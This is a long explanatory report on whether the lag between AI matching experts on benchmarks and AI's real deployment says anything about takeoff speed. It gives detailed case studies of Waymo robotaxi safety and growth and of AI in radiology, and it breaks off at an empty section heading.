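# What delays between superhuman AI performance and real deployment show about takeoff speed

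## What takeoff speed is and how a deployment lag is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched or beaten skilled people on tests of many kinds of professional work, yet years later most of those professionals still have their jobs. Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (training large neural networks on data, the basis of nearly all current AI), said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contrasted that remark with projections that radiology will keep growing for decades. Law looks similar. Language models can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

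Forecasters care about this delay because it looks like evidence about *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly the world goes from AI that does a modest share of human work to AI that can do all of it and more. Takeoff speed differs from a timeline, which is a guess at when advanced AI arrives, so a person can expect advanced AI to arrive late and still expect a fast takeoff, or the reverse. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* also distinguishes speed from continuity, since progress can follow a smooth, predictable curve and still be over in months. Speed matters mostly because it affects how much time people have to react. If the change takes a decade, governments and companies can find and fix the faults in early systems before stronger ones come, but if it takes a few weeks, they may get only one attempt.

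### Output, ability and impact

The best-known measure comes from *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018). It counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. At growth of about 3% a year, the world economy needs some 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than usual before the fastest phase began. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the economy.

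AI affects world output only when people use it, though, so the measure mixes what AI can do with what people let it do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that faster growth is a delayed effect of AI's abilities, and that humanity could lose its influence over the future during the delay. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the same issue in an online exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep most of the gains from early AI out of the output figures. One of his examples was that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy.

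By Christiano's measure, long delays in deploying weak AI make a *fast* takeoff more likely, because the four-year doubling may never happen. Most people who cite the delays conclude the opposite.

*Capability takeoff* is the rise in what AI systems are able to do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Impact takeoff* is the rise in how much AI systems change the economy and the world. Tom Davidson makes the same distinction in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, and his takeoff model covers capability, assuming no lag between developing AI and deploying it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects takeoff at full speed to last 1.5 years, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The group measures this from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top experts at virtually all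 cognitive tasks. This forecast is about capability, so it could come true even if no hospital or law firm used the resulting AI.

An economic model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the relation between the two in one line. Let *s* be the share of tasks that AI can do as well as the job requires, and *d* the fraction of that potential which the economy has taken up. The share of work that AI actually does is then

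*s*<sub>eff</sub> = *d* × *s*

and *d* stays below 1 because checking the output costs money, someone has to bear the liability, and the system has to fit in with everything else a firm runs. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in three years, while *d* stays at one tenth. Capability takeoff is complete, and AI does 10% of the work, up from 2%.

AI researchers seem to expect a wide gap of this sort. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two median forecasts from a 2023 survey of the field. These were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. Wording alone can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, so the 69-year figure is unreliable, but wording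 can hardly explain the whole gap.

### The inference from past delays

*Narrow superhuman performance* means doing one defined task better than skilled people, on a test or in the field. *General AI* means AI that can do essentially any job a person can do at a computer, including learning it on the job. According to the argument from past delays, general AI will take years to spread, as narrow AI did after it matched the experts, because it will have to get through the same hospitals, courts, insurers and purchasing departments. The transition would therefore be gradual.

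Sarma and colleagues call people who expect slow change of this kind "economic skeptics", and note that such skeptics may well expect general AI soon and doubt only that the economy will change quickly afterwards. Their view has some historical support. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues still warn against assuming that such gaps will hold for AI, partly because software can reach its users almost at once.

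Looking up dates can establish whether the delays were long, but it is harder to establish why. The cause may be *friction*, meaning anything other than missing ability that delays use, such as liability, licensing, integration, distrust or cost. Or the system may not have been good enough, whatever its test score. This distinction is probably the crux of the whole comparison, because general AI by definition has the abilities that a narrow system lacked. If a past delay came from missing ability, it is evidence about how long engineers needed to finish the system, not about how long a finished system would have to wait.

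The argument also assumes that friction which delayed a narrow tool would delay a general one. Christiano's position, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, was that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and the systems in between will take an intermediate time. If he is right, lags should already be shrinking as systems become more general, and past cases can at least partly test that. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, disputes a related inference, from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". Slow adoption across the economy also need not mean slow progress in ability, because a company that builds AI can use it for its own research without waiting for a customer, and often without waiting for a regulator.

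### Four dates

The four dates below are this report's own measure, not a standard from the literature, and serve only to compare very different kinds of work on the same terms.

1. The *benchmark date*: a system first credibly matches or beats skilled people on a standard test of the task.
2. The *field date*: a system first does so under the real conditions of the job.
3. The *launch date*: someone first offers a system to ordinary customers with no person checking each output.
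4. The *ten-percent date*: such systems do a tenth of the task's total volume.

The *deployment lag* is the time from the benchmark date to the ten-percent date. If AI does not yet do a tenth of the work, the lag is measured to today, December 2026, so it is a minimum.

The delay between the benchmark date and the field date is mostly due to limited ability, because the system can pass the test but can't yet do the job. From the field date to the launch date, the system works, but it has to be settled who may run it and who pays when it fails. From launch to ten percent, customers have to fit the system into their work, somebody has to buy the equipment, and enough people have to want it.

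Suppose a lag runs from 2014 to 2026, and the system first worked in the field in 2018 and launched in 2020. The lag is twelve years, and the eight years after 2018 are friction that might also delay a general system. If the system had instead first worked in the field in 2024 and launched in 2025, the lag would still be twelve years, but ten of them would have been spent making the system capable enough for field use. The case would then be much weaker evidence that institutions will slow general AI down.

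The split between ability and permission is rough. A regulator who refuses a licence may be worried about rare failures that a field trial was too small to reveal, in which case some of the time counted under permission belongs under ability. The dates can also come in a different order. A company can launch a product that is plainly worse than a professional if it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm, as happened with free translation websites. The launch date then comes before the benchmark date, so a long wait after the benchmark can't be a wait for permission.

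Only *autonomous use*, in which no person has to approve each output, counts when setting the launch date. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to judge is in *assistive use*, because a person still approves each output, so it doesn't count as a launch however many hospitals buy it.

The ten-percent date is based on volume of work because user counts can overstate how much a technology is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan said in his talk that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Volume can also mislead, because cheap AI can increase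 the total amount of work done. People use AI to translate web pages that they would never have paid anyone to translate, so AI can reach a tenth of the volume, or far more, without replacing any professionals. The ten-percent threshold is arbitrary, but it is high enough to exclude pilot projects.

### The four stages of Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted a related scheme from the classic theory of how innovations spread. It divides a technology's development into two stages and its diffusion into two more, and each stage has its own speed limits.

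| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation (products and applications) | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last mile; ability without reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
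| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The benchmark date falls under invention and the launch date under innovation. The ten-percent date falls somewhere in early adoption, and adaptation can continue long after that. Factories had electric motors for decades before whole sectors became more productive, so a short deployment lag does not guarantee an early effect on the economy.

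Narayanan also argues that adoption feeds back into innovation. In his view, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This makes ability and friction somewhat harder to separate, because a system may lack an ability only because friction kept it out of the places where it would have learned it.

### Why a test score runs ahead of readiness

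A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are built with clean inputs, which pushes the benchmark date early. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) observes that real work comes with vague instructions and changing surroundings, which a test can only approximate. A model can also score well on a benchmark's own inputs and do much worse when someone varies them slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this weakness as separate from accuracy, since an accuracy score cannot reveal it.

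Developers can also train a model for any task precise enough to grade, but the resulting skill may not be the one the job needs. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its score on a multiple-choice medical test but makes it less helpful to a doctor. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the underlying mistake of treating a convenient score as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. Sometimes the test was also in the model's training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the reasons why scores overstate practical usefulness.

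Tests can also err in the other direction, because an agent that could do a task may fail when it hits a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. To keep such obstacles from hiding what an agent can do, Kapoor and colleagues had one build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, with people on hand to help. The agent needed one avoidable intervention. The exercise cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on development and nearly all the rest on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

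Tests also mostly leave out the *long tail*, the many rare situations that a job contains. Suppose one case in 10,000 is of a particular rare kind. A test with 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a person who handles 50 cases a day will meet one roughly every working year. A job has many such kinds of case, and someone has to deal with each. High scores are weak evidence that a system can do so. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they increasingly reflect the easy and middling items, which least resemble the novel, ambiguous, high-stakes tasks that firms face in practice.

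Average scores are also misleading when a job has many steps. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a job has 100 steps, each depending on the ones before. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of finishing the job without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is about 99%. A small gain in benchmark score can therefore turn a system that nobody would leave unsupervised into one that many people would, so the field date may come rather suddenly after years of small improvements. Real systems do better than this calculation implies if they notice and repair their own mistakes, or if their errors are concentrated in a few hard jobs.

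## Autonomous driving

The modern history of self-driving cars begins with three races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised between 2004 and 2007. In the first, through the Mojave Desert, no car got further than about seven miles. The next year, five cars finished a 132-mile desert course. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 took place on the streets of a closed air base in California. Cars had to obey traffic law, park, merge, and give way to one another and to cars driven by people. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

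Google started a self-driving project in 2009 that became Waymo, now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public first in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Waymo's cars are at "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation, so they do all the driving with no human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

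Two rivals dropped out after serious crashes. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed underneath a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi drove another 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that a settlement of roughly $10 million followed, California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors decided to close the company in December 2024.

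### Did regulators hold back safe cars?

It is hard to find a period in the thirteen years between the Urban Challenge and the Phoenix launch when self-driving cars drove better than people and the law kept them off the road. The popular account that officials held back cars that were ready can be right only if there was such a period.

The 2007 Urban Challenge was far too short to show that a car could drive as safely as a person. Waymo estimates that a human-driven car in the cities it serves is in an injury crash about 3.8 times per million miles, or once every 265,000 miles. That is about 4,400 times the length of the Urban Challenge course, so a car could have completed the course every day for a decade and still have been more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

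Those miles contain the long tail, which is unusual in driving because the situations the cars can't handle are mostly easy for people. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of self-driving cars happen in situations that people find routine. Waymo's cars have driven into flood water and through a police scene where officers had their guns drawn. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars froze and blocked major intersections. The Cruise crash is another example, since most people who felt someone under the car would have stopped. Engineers can anticipate some of these cases, but many turn up only on the road, which is why people who think field trials limit the pace of AI development often cite driving.

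Road miles were also the only direct way to prove safety, and nobody could drive enough of them beforehand. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, worked out the numbers. Americans die on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car with a death rate *F* per mile has a chance of (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup> of driving *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is no worse than people, one needs an *n* so large that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

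*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a single death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To estimate a human-like death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need about 400 years. Google's 55 cars drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could in principle be enough to measure their rates. But those miles have to be driverless to be convincing, because when a test driver takes over, the developer has to simulate what would otherwise have happened.

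Waymo launched its driverless service before anyone had proof that it was safer than human drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators aboard, enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rate of minor collisions but little else. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. Human drivers there would average about a third of a police-reported crash over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would have been almost no evidence that Waymo was safer.

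Regulation played some part in the delay. In 2016 California still required a trained driver behind the wheel, which ruled out driverless miles. But Arizona had been trying to attract self-driving companies since 2015, and Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars operate across the state. Waymo still took until 2020 to open in Phoenix, and it reached Austin two years after San Francisco, where the rules were much stricter. After opening in Phoenix, it took four more years to grow from 74,000 driverless miles a year to 20.9 million. If permission had been the main constraint, the service should have appeared first and grown fastest where permission was easiest to get.

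RAND's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) made a better argument against caution, that society should not wait for nearly perfect cars. That may well be right as policy, but it concerns how good a car should be before launch, and in 2017 nobody could show that any driverless car had reached even the human level.

### The safety record since launch

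The first good evidence on how driverless cars' crashes compare with those of human drivers came from Waymo in 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the published result as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles.

The reliability of these percentages depends on how the analysts estimate the human crash rate. For robotaxis, they use the crash reports that federal rules require operators to file. For human drivers, they use state police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They then correct the human figures in two ways, which Waymo explains alongside its data. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. Dense districts also have more crashes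 per mile than quiet ones, so the analysts weight the human rate by where Waymo's cars drive.

They also count crashed vehicles, whereas most official statistics count crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi with one crash in 100 miles crashes as often as those drivers, but comparing it with the crash count would make it look twice as bad.

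*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, applied this method to 56.7 million miles. Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, through the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

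Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection, compared with 404 expected from the baseline. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169, presumably because a careful car can avoid running into others but can't do much about the driver behind.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers' injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, which is still nearly four times Waymo's.

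#### An outside check

Waymo's staff did most of this work. A defender of the results conceded in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* that the findings would be more credible coming from someone else. IIHS published an outside analysis in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took every federal crash report on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes left in the sample met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

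Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The study isn't wholly independent, because the mileage data still come from Waymo. It also describes its coding of the crash narratives as subjective.

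Results for single cities depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes. Their human injury rate there was 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging its cars, but the exact percentage is still highly debatable. Both comparisons put Waymo's injury rate in the city at less than a quarter of the human rate.

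Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

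#### What the critics dispute

Liu told Zipper that he didn't have enough information to judge, partly because Waymo controls what it releases and partly because its cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Excluding freeways from the baseline only partly addresses his concerns. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars and human drivers still seem to use rather different roads. The cities in Waymo's data also get hardly any snow.

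Empty cars can't explain much of the 82% drop in injury crashes. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars drive around half their California miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

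Koopman's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that Waymo pools its miles over many software versions, so a bad update could make the next version worse than the record implies. He would like companies to "reset the odometer" after major changes. Waymo replies that it tests every release before putting it on the road, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few per version for statistical analysis.

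It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare. By the time its cars had driven 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, observed that this is one death per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one death per 18 million miles to one per 500 million. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

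In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that at that rate it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo then grew so fast that in about two years its total mileage reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test. It hasn't passed that test, which allows no deaths, because of the two fatal crashes, but a safety record that looked decades away in 2024 may be only a few years away now.

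### How far robotaxis have spread

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. That number rose to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). The company was then aiming for one million by the end of 2026. By September it was operating in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

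Waymo probably did not come close to the target of a million rides a week. The best recent numbers are for California, where the public utilities regulator publishes returns. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, a state record. Waymo drove about 50.7 million driverless miles in its five main areas in the second quarter, 60% of them in California. If California's share of rides was the same as its share of miles, the five areas together had about 590,000 rides a week, and the newer cities would bring the total to a little over 600,000. To reach the target, Waymo would have had to increase its weekly rides by well over half in three months.

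Fleet size supports the same conclusion. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 robotaxis in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and roughly 3,600 across the ten largest services. California's robotaxis each give about 24 rides a day. The four million rides a month in Herger's title, which is phrased as a question, would require about 36 rides a day from every robotaxi in the country.

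The California returns also show that rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second. Hubbard links the summer dip to Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Meanwhile, the cars drove 18% more miles. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, perhaps because the fleet grew faster than demand or because Waymo was preparing its cars for new territory.

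Waymo's remote staff helped cars that had stopped 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of this "human babysitting". Waymo describes the help as extra information for a car in an unusual situation. The service still counts as autonomous use because nobody approves each manoeuvre, but the help is a labour cost that has so far grown at the same rate as the miles driven.

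Other American companies are far behind Waymo. In March 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service ran only in Austin, and only a limited number of its cars drove without a human safety monitor. By late October Tesla also had a zone in Houston, which it had just enlarged to roughly 250 square miles. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, noted that Waymo was adding about as much territory in a week. China is closer to Waymo's scale. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier.

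### How long until a tenth of driving?

Half a million rides a week sounds like a lot, but Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's second-quarter mileage comes to roughly 200 million miles a year, so its share is

200 million / 3.3 trillion ≈ 0.006%

To reach 10%, it would have to grow about 1,650-fold, or about 10.7 doublings. How long that would take depends on which period of Waymo's growth one extrapolates.

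| Growth to extrapolate | Time to double | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All paid rides, May 2024 to March 2026 (tenfold in 22 months) | 6.6 months | 6 years |
| All paid rides, April 2025 to March 2026 (twofold in 11 months) | 11 months | 10 years |
| California rides, September 2025 to September 2026 (up 50%) | 20.5 months | 18 years |

The starting share has little effect on the answer. Waymo cites 3.2 trillion miles for 2022, and using that figure changes the answer by less than a tenth of a doubling. Counting only miles with a rider aboard roughly halves Waymo's share and adds about one doubling, or seven months in the fastest row and nearly two years in the slowest. Including other companies' driverless miles would slightly reduce the number of doublings.

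The growth rate matters far more, and it has been falling. California is Waymo's most mature market, so the 50% growth there may understate what new cities can add. But the 2024–26 pace started from a tiny base, and later doublings are physically much harder than early ones. At today's mileage per car, a tenth of American driving would need close to six million robotaxis, and Waymo has fewer than 4,000. Reaching that share would mean building the cars, depots and chargers, and persuading many people to give up driving themselves. Six years therefore looks like the minimum for robotaxis. Carmakers could get there sooner by selling driverless cars to private owners, but according to IIHS, even Level 3 cars, which need a person in the driver's seat ready to take over, are still very rare.

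### What still slows expansion

Vehicles are the most obvious constraint on deployment. Waymo is replacing its ageing Jaguars with vans from the Chinese company Zeekr and with Hyundai's Ioniq 5, and it can't simply transfer its software to them. In July 2026, Waymo had only begun to let the Hyundai drive itself, with a specialist still at the wheel.

Each new city also takes preparation. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) says the company starts there by mapping the streets and running tests with specialist drivers. Waymo then usually sends out empty cars and carries employees, followed by riders from a waiting list and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, it carried its first public riders in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. In Toronto, it hopes to welcome its first riders in 2028. The process has become faster, since Waymo had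 commercial service in only three cities at the start of 2025.

Much of the delay in deploying self-driving cars looks like missing ability rather than friction. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Munich and drive it the same afternoon. A self-driving car that needs a detailed map and months of local testing first needs them because its driving ability is less general than that person's.

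The school-bus problem also reflects a lack of ability. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses, which learner drivers are taught not to do. Federal crash investigators have separately opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The cars have similar trouble at police and emergency scenes. Regulators would have had much less to investigate if the cars had handled buses properly, even though the delay an investigation causes to expansion looks regulatory from the outside.

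The need for permission constrains deployment in some places. California's regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026, and the approval increased the area on which Waymo reports from five counties to eighteen. In New York, which Waymo listed among its next markets in March, the group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was significantly higher than that of the city's existing for-hire cars. Miller (2026) argues that the claim is wrong, but it still produced alarming headlines, and a city council looking for a reason to refuse Waymo could cite it.

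Liability has been less of an obstacle than many people expected. Waymo owns the fleet, runs the software and is responsible for the crashes, and its claims record is good. But a record from Phoenix is a poor guide to risk in a snowy city or on a freeway, so the old data becomes less useful to insurers for setting prices with each move into new conditions. Waymo has agreed with the insurer Allianz Partners to set up insurance and claims handling in Europe before it launches there.

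### The four dates for driving

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark date | 2007 | Six cars complete the DARPA Urban Challenge |
| Launch date | 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| Field date | 2023 | Waymo's driverless cars have measurably fewer injury crashes than people, on surface streets in mapped cities |
| Ten-percent date | Not reached | Waymo drives about 0.006% of American miles |

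The deployment lag is 19 years so far. The launch came before the field date because a company could only show that its cars were safer than people by letting them drive without a human driver. The cars may have been better than people from the start in 2020, but there was too little data to tell.

Going by these dates, developing the ability to drive took at least 13 of the 19 years, or 16 if the ability is dated from the 2023 evidence. A working system has been spreading for the other three to six years, and part of that time was still spent improving the cars so they could handle freeways, school buses and unfamiliar cities.

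The 2007 benchmark date is the weak point. Cars first passed a standard test that year, in the Urban Challenge, but the test didn't show that they could beat skilled drivers. No person drove the course for comparison, and the winning car averaged about 14 miles an hour. If the benchmark has to be beating skilled drivers, the lag starts with the crash comparisons of 2023 and is three years so far.

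## Medical imaging

Radiology looked easier to automate than driving because the input is already digital, much of the work is recognising patterns, and researchers can score the answers. Radiologists are doctors who read medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Hinton made his forecast about them at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He allowed ten years at most for it to come true, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

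The ten years have now passed. In May 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Even if this narrower forecast came true, radiologists could still be needed, because software that reads images better than they do could still be unable to do the rest of their job. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the original talk, found the prediction compelling but the advice to stop training radiologists much less obvious.

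### What CheXNet was tested on

The best-known evidence for Hinton's view came a year later, when Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that a neural network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. The team trained the network on nearly 100,000 X-rays from a public collection and tested it on another 420. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled the same 420.

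The researchers compared the readers by their F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia, and recall, *R*, is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that the reader flags:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so it only just excluded zero. One of the four radiologists scored slightly higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

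The test had no independent diagnosis of which patients had pneumonia, though. The researchers took each reader's labels in turn as the truth and scored the others against them. F1 then measures how much two readers' lists of pneumonia cases overlap. Scores around 0.4 mean the readers disagreed a great deal, and CheXNet's lead means it agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than a typical radiologist agreed with the other readers. That was impressive in 2017, but it doesn't show that CheXNet was right more often than a radiologist about who had pneumonia.

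The radiologists also had less information than they normally would. They knew nothing about the patient and saw only the front view of the chest, although Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. According to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner objected that doctors diagnose pneumonia from a range of information, of which the X-ray is only one part. He thought the paper had been careful to claim only that it detected pneumonia on X-rays, and he blamed the publicity for the confusion. The blogger aqsalose noted that Oakden-Rayner also considered the labels in the training data, which software had extracted from written radiology reports, not good enough for training medical diagnosis systems.

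### Radiologists and cleared devices since then

The United States had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, up from 34,328 in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew about as fast, so there were still about 11 radiologists per 100,000 people. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of radiologists had grown by about 10% over the past decade. Growth was much faster at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

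The number of radiologists is a poor guide to demand for them, because each takes five or six years to train and training places are limited. Pay should react sooner, and it has risen. The latest average, in Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, comes from a survey that included only about 177 radiologists, so the exact figure is uncertain. But Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* also reports a large rise, 48% between 2015 and 2025. In May 2026, about 1,470 American radiology jobs had been open for more than 60 days.

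The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had let 1,614 AI-enabled devices onto the market by September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Being on the market doesn't mean that a device works better than a radiologist, or even that it helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices on an earlier list to a registered prospective trial, and found that researchers had tested just three for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

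### What the software could not do

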